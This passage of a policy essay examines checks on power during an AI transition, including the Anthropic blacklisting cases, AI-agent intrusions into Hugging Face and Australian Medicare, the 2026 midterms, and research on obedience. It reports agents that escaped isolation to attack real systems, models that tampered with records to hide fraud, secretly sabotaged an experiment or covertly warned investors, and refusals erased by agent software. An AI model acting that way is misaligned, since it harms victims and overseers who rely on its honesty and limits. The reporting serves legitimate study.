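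In February 2026 Trump and his defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, accused Anthropic of endangering national security. On 4 March Hegseth formally designated the company a supply chain risk under two separate laws. Besides ending the department's own contract, the label lets the government forbid its contractors to use Anthropic's products in their work for it. Anthropic filed two lawsuits because challenges under one law go to a federal trial court, while challenges under the other go straight to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit.

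Anthropic won the first case in August, when Judge Rita Lin, in California, struck down one designation. She found that it broke the statute and that the government had unconstitutionally punished the company for speaking publicly about AI. She wrote that the officials had wanted "to make a public example out of Anthropic for its 'arrogance'", as quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*. She saw no articulable basis for believing that the company would sabotage its own model.

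In late September the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation 2–1. The statute lets the department exclude a supplier that might sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. The majority took "manipulate" to include arranging or controlling the product for any reason, honest or not. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared" Anthropic might design Claude to refuse national-security work that the contract allowed, according to the Associated Press' *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026).

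The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the military version of Claude after delivery. But according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the majority thought it was enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates. The majority also cited occasions when Claude had refused tasks, although Anthropic had since fixed those problems. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, dissenting, did not think "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" was the kind of risk Congress had in mind.

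The Pentagon has a reasonable argument. An army cannot easily plan an operation around software that might decline to help, and most people would want elected officials to decide how the military fights. Aschenbrenner makes the same argument against leaving powerful weapons under a company's control. But the Pentagon could have addressed this concern by ending its contract and buying from someone else. Anthropic argued that an immediate designation was not the only reasonable option, and the majority disagreed.

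On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the panel had turned a law aimed at hostile foreign actors into one that could reach every government contractor. On 18 November the administration asked the court to refuse, saying the case raised no question of broad legal importance (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted the court would agree to rehear the case, because the court has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. The second label stands until the court does so. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer points out that the government had to win only once, since either label is enough to make contractors avoid Claude.

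This case had most of the features that made the steel seizure easy to correct, yet the designation is still in force nine months later. That is probably because judges defer to the executive branch much more on national security, and in 1952 the justices did not accept that the Korean War made the steel mills a military matter.

If the September ruling survives, it will be easier for the government to blacklist another supplier. Suppliers will know that the government can blacklist them for building limits into an AI system and saying so. Companies might then agree to every lawful use and keep quiet about any concerns, so the public would not learn of them. Neither court decided whether the government may use AI for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons, so that question remains with Congress.

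### How the agents' break-ins became public

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers, disclosed that its systems had been broken into earlier that month. The attack had ended three days before, and the company did not know who was responsible. On 20 July OpenAI concluded that the attackers were probably its own AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks by themselves), which it had been testing for hacking ability. In August METR reported that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

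Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured security tests dating back to April. It disclosed a fourth incident in September. Later that month, OpenAI announced that its agents had probed American government websites during the summer.

So the public learned of these intrusions mainly from the companies that caused them, and in one case first from the victim. The companies deserve credit for this, since saying nothing would have been easier, but detection depended on each company searching its own records and deciding to publish what it found. Hugging Face could tell that it was under attack, but only OpenAI could easily connect the attack to a test.

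Journalists were the first to report other parts of the story. The Wall Street Journal revealed in late September that OpenAI had shelved the release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after internal safety tests. The press did best on AI chip sales to China, which left evidence outside the companies.

The United States bars Nvidia from selling its most advanced chips to Chinese companies. Megaspeed, a data centre company in Singapore and a major Nvidia customer, had faced allegations that it helped move such chips to China. Commerce Department agents had investigated it for months until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them, and the case then went to the Justice Department. On 29 October *The New York Times* reported that American intelligence officials believed a former Megaspeed executive was a Chinese intelligence asset. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) records that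 on 16 November the Commerce Department issued an interim rule against renting restricted chips to Chinese AI developers through data centres abroad, and that a week later it put Megaspeed on its list of restricted companies. The department took both steps within 25 days of the *Times* report, having taken neither in the months before, although it says that it followed proper procedure throughout.

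Employees are the other source of information inside AI companies. In 2026 a group of them published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", while Amodei and other executives were also discussing a slowdown. No company had to act on it, and signing a letter is a much smaller sacrifice than refusing to work. But the companies still need these people, so a letter from them carries an implied threat that a letter from the public does not. The threat will weaken if AI takes over more of the research, as it has begun to do at Anthropic.

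### The Australian case

In June 2026 AI agents got into a system belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government found out only in September, and Parliament held a hearing in October.

Almost all of the delay came from the first step. Once ministers knew, the issue reached a public hearing in about a month. American institutions had no particular reason to act quickly, because the people whose health system was involved could not vote in American elections. Australians had to rely on their own parliament, which can embarrass a foreign company and change Australian law but cannot supervise a laboratory in California.

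Many of the people whom American AI systems could harm live abroad. The five American channels of correction give them very little recourse apart from press coverage and whatever pressure an allied government can apply. Aschenbrenner's proposed coalition of democracies would give some of them a say, but no such coalition exists.

### Investigations and a voluntary accord

Two federal inquiries into AI companies are under way. On or shortly before 9 September 2026, Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. On 30 September an official at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating several AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic. The New York Post first reported the investigation, and Axios reported that it had been under way for weeks.

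The FTC can demand documents from a company and sue it for deceiving consumers, so it could establish facts that journalists cannot. But it has recently been cautious about AI. In December 2025 it cancelled an order against Rytr, an AI writing tool that could produce fake reviews, because nobody had shown that customers used it that way. As Hancock explains, the agency now wants evidence of actual harm before it acts against an AI tool. That standard would not protect OpenAI in the Hugging Face case, where the harm was real, but it could prevent the agency from acting on a near miss. In July 2026 the FTC also voted two to nothing to propose declaring that federal law displaces some state AI laws. Since *Trump v. Slaughter*, the president can dismiss its commissioners at will, so the investigation will probably go only as far as he allows.

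On 29 September Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee safety. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force. *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* (Franzen, 2026) cites a Semafor report that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, started the discussions and circulated language that went into the final text.

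An accord like this takes effect faster than a statute. This one took effect within weeks of the disclosures, whereas New York's RAISE Act came into force more than a year after it was signed. A company that signed publicly would also find it embarrassing to dismiss its auditor. But nobody can sue if a company breaks its promise, and the companies choose their own auditors. The accord may be most useful as a draft for legislation, a possibility its text leaves open.

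### The midterm elections

On 3 November 2026 Democrats won both houses of Congress. As of 1 December, Lau and colleagues counted at least 259 House seats for the Democrats to the Republicans' 173, and 56 of the 100 Senate seats. Their Senate gains included Texas, South Carolina and Kansas, where no Democrat had won a Senate race since 1932. They also took six governorships, which gave them 30, and control of at least 50 of the 99 state legislative chambers, according to Bonatesta (2026), *Voters favored limiting data center development*.

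The AI industry and its investors spent heavily, mostly on the losing side. Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) reported that Musk alone gave $474 million to Republicans, conservative groups and candidates friendly to AI, the most one donor has ever spent on an election cycle. About $224 million of that went to Texas (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, 2026). The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $116 million, mainly to Republicans, and Brockman and his wife gave $50 million. In South Carolina, a pro-industry group spent $4.8 million in the last weeks trying to save the Republican senator, who lost.

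Industry spending had been more effective in the primaries. White, in *Election results*, tracked $133.8 million that super PACs linked to AI and cryptocurrency spent on primaries for 88 seats. They got the result they wanted in 80, though some of the candidates they backed would probably have won anyway. Alex Bores, a sponsor of the RAISE Act, lost a House primary in New York in which the industry spent heavily against him. Advertising matters more in primaries because few people vote and many of them know little about the candidates. An industry that wants to avoid regulation might learn from 2026 to spend its money earlier and in both parties.

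The companies also disagreed among themselves. Leading the Future, the super PAC that Brockman and Andreessen help fund, opposed Public First, which wants stricter rules and has ties to Anthropic, in several primaries. Both groups mostly stayed out of competitive races in November. Madison hoped rival interests would check one another, and this rivalry was a little like that, though the public had to choose between two groups with money from AI companies.

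It is harder to say how much AI contributed to the result. In an NBC exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, according to Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms*. But voters could call several things major, so the poll does not show that AI mattered more than other issues. Democrats discussing strategy the next day said voters wanted lower prices, affordable health care and an end to the conflict in the Middle East, according to News From The States' *Following midterm landslide, Democrats pressed by supporters to deliver on promises* (2026). Concerns about AI and prices overlap, because many people blame data centres for higher electricity bills.

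AI probably helped Democrats most in places with many data centres, such as Ohio, where Sherrod Brown called his opponent "the face of data centers" and won a Senate seat. But their wide margins in Kansas and South Carolina reflect a national mood. Many people who voted for cheaper groceries therefore also elected legislators who want to regulate AI. In another year, an equally angry electorate might elect legislators who do not.

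The new majorities take over in January 2027. Democrats have promised to investigate AI companies' disclosure of safety incidents, the government's use of AI surveillance and the administration's chip exports. Senator Ed Markey has suggested that technology executives will receive many subpoenas. Hakeem Jeffries, who is likely to become speaker of the House, has not ruled out a special committee on AI, but some incoming committee chairs are lobbying against one to protect their own jurisdiction. Madison expected politicians' ambition to help keep the government in check, but in this case it could slow Congress down. A new caucus of more than two dozen House members from both parties intends to help Congress respond when an AI system malfunctions.

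Trahan's FRONTIER Act is the most developed bill. Politico reported that her new version would expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits when AI systems help to build their successors with little human involvement. To pass it, Democrats would need at least four Republican senators to end a filibuster, which lets a minority of senators block most bills. If Trump vetoed it, they would need 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican members of the House to override him. Investigations need only a majority, so Democrats can detect mistakes better almost at once, but changing the law before the 2028 presidential election will be much harder.

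### Voting on data centres

Local ballot measures let people vote on one question without weighing it against everything else. News reports after 3 November gave different totals for measures on data centres, including "nearly 40", 41, 45 and 46. Bonatesta's count of 41 for the election encyclopedia Ballotpedia is the best supported, because it breaks the measures down by type and outcome. Newsweek's *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) also lists 41. The figure of 45 comes from *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026), a tracker by the consulting firm Redbud Consulting, which uses its own rule about which questions to include.

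On that count, voters favoured limits on data centres in 40 of 41 cases. They approved 27 measures against data centres, including five complete bans and twelve partial ones, and defeated 13 measures in favour of them. Some of these measures were only advisory. The exception was Harwood, a North Dakota town of fewer than a thousand people, where voters rejected an extra review for large developments. The trackers' totals differ, but all of them found that nearly every vote went the same way. Fox 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026) quotes Keith Durkin, a professor in Ohio, who found similar opposition in cities, suburbs and farming areas.

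These votes are fast and locally binding, but they have changed little nationally. Local governments had already enacted more than 300 bans before the election, and Tom's Hardware's *AI data centers comprehensively defeated at US midterm elections* reported that these had delayed only three developments. Their combined capacity was 2.3 gigawatts, about 6% of the 38 gigawatts the industry expects to start operating by 2027. Developers can try another town if one turns them away. Voters were also mostly worried about electricity bills, water and noise, and blocking a building for those reasons doesn't change how a company tests its models elsewhere.

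### How the cases scored

The table applies the four steps to the main cases as they stood in early December 2026.

| Case | Detected? | Contested? | Reversed? | Harder to repeat? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-year ban on state AI laws | Yes, the text was public | Yes, in Congress and by the states | Yes, before it took effect | No, supporters tried again within five months |
| Federal pressure on Utah and Colorado | Yes | Partly, no court ruled | No, one bill died and one law became weaker | Not yet |
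| Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic | Yes, both sides argued in public | Yes, in two courts | Partly, one label fell and the other stands | No, the September ruling makes it easier |
| AI agents' break-ins in the United States | Late, mostly by the companies themselves | Partly, by Senator Hawley and possibly the FTC | Partly, OpenAI paused some training | Partly, through state reporting laws and a voluntary accord |
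| AI agents' access to Australian Medicare | After about three months | Yes, in the Australian parliament | Not by the hearing | Not in American law |
| Restricted chips and Megaspeed | Yes, with help from the press | Yes, in the press and Congress | Partly, Commerce restricted the company | Partly, through an interim rule |
| Unpopular data centres | Yes | Yes, in 41 local votes | In those towns | In those towns |
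| Reliance on AI companies' own safeguards | Yes, after the 2026 incidents | Yes, in the midterm campaign | Not yet | Not yet, the FRONTIER Act is pending |

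## Evidence on Whether Rulers Need Their People's Cooperation

In all of these cases, people still did most of the work of government. The sceptics' prediction is about a government that no longer needs most of those people, and no such government has ever existed. *Gradual Disempowerment* points out that it is hard to tell how much people gain from being needed, because societies have always needed them. The evidence is therefore indirect. It concerns whether people refuse orders more often than AI systems would, and whether rulers grant rights because they need taxes, workers and soldiers.

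### Uprisings

*Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), by the political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan, compares 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006 that tried to overthrow a government or free a territory. The nonviolent campaigns succeeded about twice as often. Chenoweth and Stephan's explanation resembles the sceptics' view of power, since they think a large unarmed movement wins by persuading soldiers, officials, business owners and workers to stop cooperating. In Serbia in 2000, security forces refused to fire on demonstrators. In South Africa, many white business owners turned against apartheid after strikes, boycotts and foreign sanctions.

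*The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (Chenoweth 2020) extended the count to 628 campaigns up to 2019, of which 565 had ended.

| Outcome | Nonviolent campaigns | Violent campaigns |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeded | 51% | 26% |
| Succeeded in part | 16% | 12% |
| Failed | 33% | 61% |

A campaign counts as a success if it brought down the government or won independence within a year of its peak, and Chenoweth acknowledges that other scholars dispute this definition. Critics such as the political scientist Fabrice Lehoucq also think the data omit too many failures, since a protest that police crush in its first week leaves few records. Soldiers often abandon a ruler because he is about to fall, so some defections are a result of a movement's success and not its cause.

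The success rate has also dropped. In the 1990s as many as 65% of nonviolent campaigns succeeded, but since 2010 fewer than 34% have. Governments have learned to infiltrate movements and provoke them into violence, and they can watch people who organise online, but Chenoweth puts more weight on changes in the movements. At its peak, the average campaign involved 2.7% of the population in the 1990s and 1.3% after 2010, and more than half of recent campaigns had a violent fringe. Movements have also come to rely on marches, which do less damage to a government than general strikes. If that is right, the decline does not show that rulers need people less. Even so, most rulers who faced these campaigns after 2010 survived with ordinary human police, before AI could have helped them much.

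The organisers of the "No Kings" protests against Trump estimated that nearly 7 million Americans, or about 2% of the population, took part in October 2025. That share is larger than the recent average for campaigns that try to topple governments, though the American protesters were not trying to do that. But they marched on a Saturday, so hardly anyone had to miss work. On Chenoweth's account, fewer people in the right jobs could have put more pressure on the government by staying home from work on a weekday.

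### When soldiers and officials refuse

Soldiers are more likely to refuse to suppress a crowd when they have something in common with it. In 2011 Tunisia's army, which drew its conscripts from the general population, did not save the president. In Bahrain the ruling family is Sunni and most of the protesters were Shia. The government had recruited many of its police from Sunni communities abroad, Saudi Arabia sent troops to support it, and the uprising failed. Bahrain's king needed human cooperation as much as Tunisia's president did, but he could get it from people who had little sympathy with his subjects.

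A refusal also matters less if the ruler can easily replace the person who refuses. In May 1989 General Xu Qinxian would not lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing. The army court-martialled him, and other commanders carried out the order. German officials had more success in March 1920, when right-wing soldiers seized Berlin and made Wolfgang Kapp chancellor. Senior civil servants would not work for Kapp, the central bank would not give him money without an authorised signature, and the unions called a general strike. He gave up after four days. Yet many German officials served Hitler from 1933, after he took office legally. This is a reason to doubt that American officials would resist a president whose lawyers have approved an order.

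Most people obey even when they would face little punishment for refusing. Historian Christopher Browning's *Ordinary Men* (1992) examines a German police battalion of about 500 men that was ordered in July 1942 to shoot Jews in the Polish village of Józefów. Before the killing began, the commander offered to excuse any of the older men who did not feel able to take part. About a dozen accepted. Others avoided shooting later in the day, and Browning estimated that 10% to 20% of the men assigned to shoot got out of it.

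Stanley Milgram's experiment at Yale, published in 1963, is the best-known test of obedience. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) describes how 40 men believed they were helping a scientist and giving electric shocks to another volunteer. The shocks were fake, but all 40 men went as far as 300 volts, and 26 (65%) continued to the maximum of 450. In a later version, each man sat beside two actors who refused to go on, and only 4 of 40 gave the final shock. People find it much easier to refuse after someone else has, which helps explain why open resignations such as those of 1973 matter even when the order is carried out. If software does most of the work, fewer people are present to set the example or follow it.

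Quiet resistance by American officials is real but modest. In *Ideology and Performance in Public Organizations* (2023), Jörg Spenkuch, Edoardo Teso and Guo Xu matched federal personnel records from 1997 to 2019 with voter registrations. They found that cost overruns on government contracts were about 8% higher than average when the official handling them belonged to the party opposing the president. They think low morale explains this better than sabotage. A president would gain something from removing such friction, but the figure suggests that most civil servants already do their jobs whoever is in power.

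Even a low rate of refusal can be a strong check when many people must carry out an order. If each person has an independent 10% chance of refusing, the chance that everyone complies is 35% for ten people and about 0.5% for fifty. Refusals protect the public only if the people who refuse are hard to replace, as the officials of the German central bank were, or if someone outside hears about the refusal. Xu was easy to replace, and the public learned of the refusal only later.

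### Asking people and machines to cheat

The clearest comparison of people with AI systems comes from *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025), a set of 13 experiments published in *Nature*. The basic task was to report ten rolls of a die, each paying one cent for a one, two cents for a two, and so on, so anyone could cheat by reporting higher numbers.

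In one study, 390 people wrote instructions for someone else to report die rolls on their behalf. The researchers gave the instructions to AI models and to 975 other people, and paid the human agents for following them. Nearly all the agents, human or machine, obeyed instructions to be honest. The researchers then repeated the test with a task in which participants could hide income from a tax that went to the Red Cross. Across the two tasks, people carried out about 25% to 40% of the instructions to cheat as much as possible, while the models carried out about 95% in the die task and 60% in the tax task. Human agents also refused instructions written for machines, so the wording does not explain the gap.

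The researchers then tried adding warnings to the instructions. Reminding the models that dishonesty violates fairness changed little except with GPT-4, the oldest of the four models. A direct ban on misreporting die rolls worked best when it came at the end of the user's message. To rely on such bans, a government would have to want them and think of one in advance for every kind of wrongdoing.

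The people giving the instructions were also less honest when they delegated to a machine. About 95% of participants were honest when they reported the rolls themselves, and about 75% were honest when they had to write exact rules for a machine. When they could turn a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit", only about 15% chose full accuracy. The dial let them get the machine to cheat without telling it to. An official could do the same by telling an AI system to collect more from audits and not asking how it chose the taxpayers.

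The stakes in these experiments were tiny, and no one risked prison or a career. The human agents were also strangers working online, with less to lose by refusing than an employee has. Browning's policemen and Milgram's volunteers refused much less often. So the experiments probably exaggerate how often real subordinates would say no, though they still show a large gap between people and machines on the same task. Köbis and colleagues add that delegating to a machine may leave more evidence than delegating to a person. A written instruction to an AI system can be easier to prove in court than a spoken hint, if someone keeps the records and the court can get them.

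### What newer models do

The four models in those experiments date from 2023 and 2024, and AI companies have since trained their models to refuse more. Several experiments in 2026 tested newer models on similar requests, but none gave the same task to people, so they cannot show whether the gap has closed.

In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) had AI models work on the simulated laptop of a founder who is closing his company. The founder has quietly paid himself $35,000 and asks the model to help with the final paperwork, including a file that records the payment. They ran the scenario 20 times with each of 13 models and counted how often each model altered records in a way that could hide evidence.

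| Developer | Runs out of 20 in which the model tampered with records |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.6: 0. Opus 4.8: 1. Opus 4.5: 2. Opus 4.7: 3. Opus 4.6: 8 |
| Google | Gemini 3.5 Flash: 0. Gemini 3.1 Pro: 6. Gemini 3 Flash: 13 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5: 13. GPT-5.4: 17 |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K2.6: 17 |
| xAI | Grok 4.3: 19 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek V4: 20 |

The researchers warn against reading this as a ranking, since they searched for a scenario that would produce failures and developed it mainly against two models. Two of the five researchers also work at Anthropic, whose models did well. But the spread from 0 to 20 is too wide to be due to chance.

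Models varied similarly in other tests. In *I must delete the evidence* (2026), a company tells its AI agent to suppress evidence of fraud and violence. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and o3 and two Claude models always refused, while GLM 4.7, from the Chinese company Z.ai, always complied and Gemini 3 Pro nearly always did. GPT-5.2 also tried to warn other employees in the building. A forum post, *Frontier agents don’t comply with standards, even when instructed to*, reports that 16 models broke their makers' usage rules at rates from 2% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 79% for Grok 4.3.

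These results make the average refusal rate less important than the sceptics or their critics might expect. A president with an unlawful plan would choose a model that complies, or have engineers retrain one that its developer has released for anyone to modify. He can choose his human staff too, but he cannot test each of them 20 times in private before deciding whom to trust, as he could with a model.

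Models can also disobey in ways that resemble the tactics of human officials. In another of the simulations by Lynch and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro had objected to an experiment on an AI system. In 11 of 20 runs it secretly sabotaged the work, sometimes by replacing a file so that the experiment would have no effect. In the fraud scenario, GPT-5.5 sometimes secretly warned the founder's investors. The developers treat such conduct as a fault. Under OpenAI's published rules, its models should refuse but must not act "as an enforcer of laws or morality", which includes whistleblowing. There are good reasons for this, since a model can be wrong about who is guilty. But models could then resist only by refusing openly, and only the person giving the order would see the refusal. By contrast, Johnnie Walters kept the list of Nixon's enemies he had refused to audit and later gave it to Congress.

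Someone can also wear down an AI model's refusal or not record it. *Open-source LLMs administer maximum electric shocks in a Milgram-like obedience experiment* (Pihlakas and Dagohoy, 2026) tested 11 models that anyone can download. In the condition closest to Milgram's, the models gave the final shock in 65 of 330 trials (about 20%), while 65% of Milgram's volunteers did. Six models never gave it, and three gave it in at least half their trials. The models may have recognised a famous experiment, and the paper cites a 2026 re-analysis suggesting that Milgram's volunteers were not simply following instructions either.

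The software around the models affected how often they obeyed. Programs that run AI agents often shorten the record of earlier steps to save money. When the researchers deleted the models' own comments from that record and kept only their choices, the share of trials that reached the final shock rose from 20% to 32%. DeepSeek-V3 went from none of its 30 trials to 18. Models also sometimes refused in the wrong format, so the program discarded the answer and asked again, and the model could then comply. A human official remembers having refused, and his boss cannot erase that memory.

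### Oil and democracy

Evidence on whether rulers grant rights because they need taxpayers comes mostly from countries with oil. The sceptics would expect a government that can live on oil money to listen to its people less. Michael Ross, a political scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, tested this in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001). Using data on 113 countries from 1971 to 1997, he compared each country's dependence on oil exports with its later score on a ten-point scale of democracy, allowing for income, religion and other differences. He estimated that being as dependent on oil as Angola, Nigeria or Kuwait was in 1995 would lower a country's score by about 1.5 points.

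In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo challenged the claim that oil makes countries less democratic. They objected that countries with oil differ from those without it in ways no one can fully measure. Saudi Arabia, for example, was an absolute monarchy before anyone found oil there, so comparing it with Denmark tells us little about the effect of oil. Haber and Menaldo instead followed 168 countries over time, some from as early as 1800, and compared each one's progress with that of neighbours that did not depend on oil or minerals. Countries did not become less democratic as their income from oil and minerals grew, and some estimates suggested the opposite.

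Ross and Jørgen Juel Andersen replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) that the long period hides a change in the 1970s. Until then, foreign companies kept much of the profit from oil in poorer countries. Governments then took over the industry and its profits, after which oil did make a dictatorship less likely to become a democracy. The two sides disagree partly because they studied different periods. In 2015 Joseph Wright, Erica Frantz and Barbara Geddes, who also compared each country with itself over time, found that oil helps dictatorships survive mainly by protecting them from rival elites. Oil money pays for larger armies, which may deter coups.

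The studies partly support the optimists. The finding that has held up best is that oil helps dictators stay in power, and there is much less evidence that it turns established democracies into dictatorships. The United States would enter an AI transition after two centuries of elections. The change in the 1970s may also matter for how Americans organise AI. If private companies earn the profits from AI and the government taxes them along with everyone else, its position would be somewhat like that of oil states before they took over their industries. A government project of the kind Aschenbrenner expects would put more of the money and technology in the state's hands.

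### Norway, Louisiana and Alaska

Norway is the optimists' best example. Its men had won the vote by 1898 and its women by 1913, more than half a century before companies found a large oil field in Norwegian waters in 1969. Norway has remained one of the most democratic countries in the world. Its government saves most of the oil money in a fund now worth about $2 trillion. Since 2001, politicians who could have spent that money to win elections have instead set themselves the goal of spending only the fund's expected return, currently about 3% a year.

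But the Norwegian government still needs Norwegians, who pay high taxes on their income and spending and staff the hospitals, schools and oil platforms. If AI did that work, Norway would have the oil money without the taxpayers, and no one knows how its institutions would behave then. Norway's good record shows that strong institutions can survive a large windfall, but the optimists need to show that they can also survive when the government no longer needs its people.

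The resource-rich American states are a closer match in law and culture, and their record is mixed. In *Lessons from Strange Cases* (2008), Ellis Goldberg, Erik Wibbels and Eric Mvukiyehe found that, over 73 years, states that depended on natural resources grew more slowly and had less competitive politics. Louisiana is the worst case. Huey Long, who became governor in 1928, used taxes on oil to pay for roads and free schoolbooks, and used state jobs to reward his supporters. By 1935 he was a United States senator and still controlled the state legislature. An assassin killed him that year, but his organisation kept power until federal prosecutors convicted several of its leaders after a scandal in 1939. Voters elected a reformer in 1940. The correction relied on a federal government that his organisation did not control. If the federal government went wrong during an AI transition, there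 would be no higher government to prosecute it.

Oil has supplied most of Alaska's own revenue for decades. Alaskans have paid no state income tax since 1980, and each resident receives a yearly dividend from an oil fund. In 2016 Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of the money for the dividend because oil prices had fallen. The state supreme court ruled in 2017 that the legislature and governor could set the amount like any other spending, so residents had no guaranteed right to it. But the dividend became a central issue in the next election, and the winner had promised to pay it in full. Alaskans had little economic leverage over a state that did not tax their incomes, yet politicians still competed for their votes. As with pensions, voters had this influence because officials counted the votes fairly.

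Unlike AI, oil does not replace workers. The Gulf monarchies are the closest example of what happens when citizens' labor is replaced, because they have brought in foreigners to do most of the work. Nearly nine in ten people living in Qatar are foreigners, who cannot vote and risk deportation if they strike. Qatari citizens are rich, and many have comfortable government jobs. In 2021 they elected most of an advisory council for the first time, and in a referendum in November 2024 over 90% of voters approved ending those elections. Kuwait had the strongest parliament in the Gulf for about sixty years, with interruptions. In May 2024 the emir suspended it for up to four years and met little public resistance.

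These countries look much like the world Hadshar fears, in which people are comfortable but powerless. But they were never full democracies, and one advisory council is a small thing to give up. Kuwait's parliament also lasted for decades while oil money funded the state. These cases support the view that citizens whom the state does not need may fail to win political power, but they are weaker evidence on whether Americans would lose the power they already have.

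### Taxes and armies

The most direct evidence that taxation makes people demand a voice comes from Kananga, a city in the Democratic Republic of Congo. Jonathan Weigel's *The Participation Dividend of Taxation* (2020) reports an experiment in which the government sent property tax collectors to randomly chosen neighbourhoods among the city's 356. Few people in the city had ever paid a formal tax. Residents of the neighbourhoods that collectors visited were about five percentage points (31%) more likely to attend a public meeting or send in an assessment of the government. Taking part cost the average person about a day's household income.

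*Does Taxation Lead to Representation?* (Ross, 2004) found that, across 113 countries, governments tended to become more democratic when taxes rose relative to the services people received, but not when taxes took a larger share of income. People seem to mobilise against poor value for their taxes more than against taxation itself. A government with AI revenue could offer good services and low taxes, which would give people little to complain about.

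About 40% of American households owe no federal income tax in a typical year, and their members have the same right to vote as anyone else. Most of these households still pay payroll or sales taxes, but the example suggests that paying taxes matters more for winning rights than for keeping them.

Governments also often gave their people something in return when they needed millions of soldiers. Britain extended the vote to all adult men and many women in 1918. Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage found that the countries that mobilised mass armies for the First World War raised taxes on the rich much more than those that did not. In 1971, during the Vietnam War, the United States lowered the voting age to 18, partly because 18-year-olds could be drafted. *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (2014), by Scheve, Stasavage and Massimiliano Onorato, covers thirteen great powers from 1600 to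 2000. It attributes the rise of mass armies to railways, which allowed governments to move and feed them in the nineteenth century, and their decline to accurate long-range weapons, which made them less useful in the late twentieth.

Military service did not guarantee rights, however. Tsarist Russia conscripted millions of peasants but gave them little say in government. Black Americans fought in both world wars, but most of those in the South could not vote until 1965. They won the vote through protest, lawsuits and an act of Congress, and their war service was one argument among many.

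The United States ended the draft in 1973 and no one lost the vote, which is perhaps the strongest fact on the optimists' side. The government no longer needed most young men as soldiers, yet political rights that partly rested on that need have survived for more than fifty years. But the public may have lost some influence over war. In *Drafting Support for War* (2011), Michael Horowitz and Matthew Levendusky found in survey experiments that Americans support a war less if it would require a draft. When Congress voted on the war with Iran in March 2026, no member had to face parents whose sons might be drafted. During those fifty years, the state also still needed almost everyone as a worker and taxpayer, which AI could change.

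### What AI has replaced so far

By late 2026, AI had taken over some of the American government's analysis but few of the jobs that involve using force. Rozenshtein listed the main examples in 2025. FBI software assesses thousands of calls to its tip line each day, and federal cybersecurity systems block over a billion suspicious connection requests a year. The number of federal uses of generative AI, which produces text, images or code, had grown ninefold in a year. In July 2025 the Defense Department signed AI contracts worth up to $800 million. That December it opened a chatbot service to about three million military and civilian staff and contractors.

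Those figures do not show how many people AI has replaced, and agencies publish lists of their AI systems without counting the jobs each one has ended. In some agencies, staff left first and managers then turned to AI to cope. The Internal Revenue Service lost about a quarter of its staff in 2025, and in November it began using AI agents from the software company Salesforce in several offices, including its chief lawyer's. Salesforce said the agents would not make final decisions. Some earlier uses of AI went badly. ProPublica reported in June 2025 that a DOGE engineer had used AI to look for contracts that the Department of Veterans Affairs could cancel, and that the system had valued some contracts at $34 million when they were worth as little as $35,000.

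The military has gone further in one area. Rozenshtein cites Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that uses AI to analyse images and find targets, in which 20 people now do work that once took 2,000. The figure comes from comparing one Army unit with the targeting staff of the 2003 invasion of Iraq, so it may not apply elsewhere, but it illustrates what the sceptics fear. If each person has the same 1% chance as before of exposing an unlawful plan, the chance that at least one does so falls from near certainty among 2,000 people to about 18% among 20.

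Finding a target is only one part of an attack, and people still maintain aircraft, load weapons, guard bases and hold captured ground. A 2023 Pentagon directive required "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force but did not define which levels are appropriate. Drones have reduced the number of soldiers at the front in Ukraine, but both sides still need large armies and have struggled to recruit enough men.

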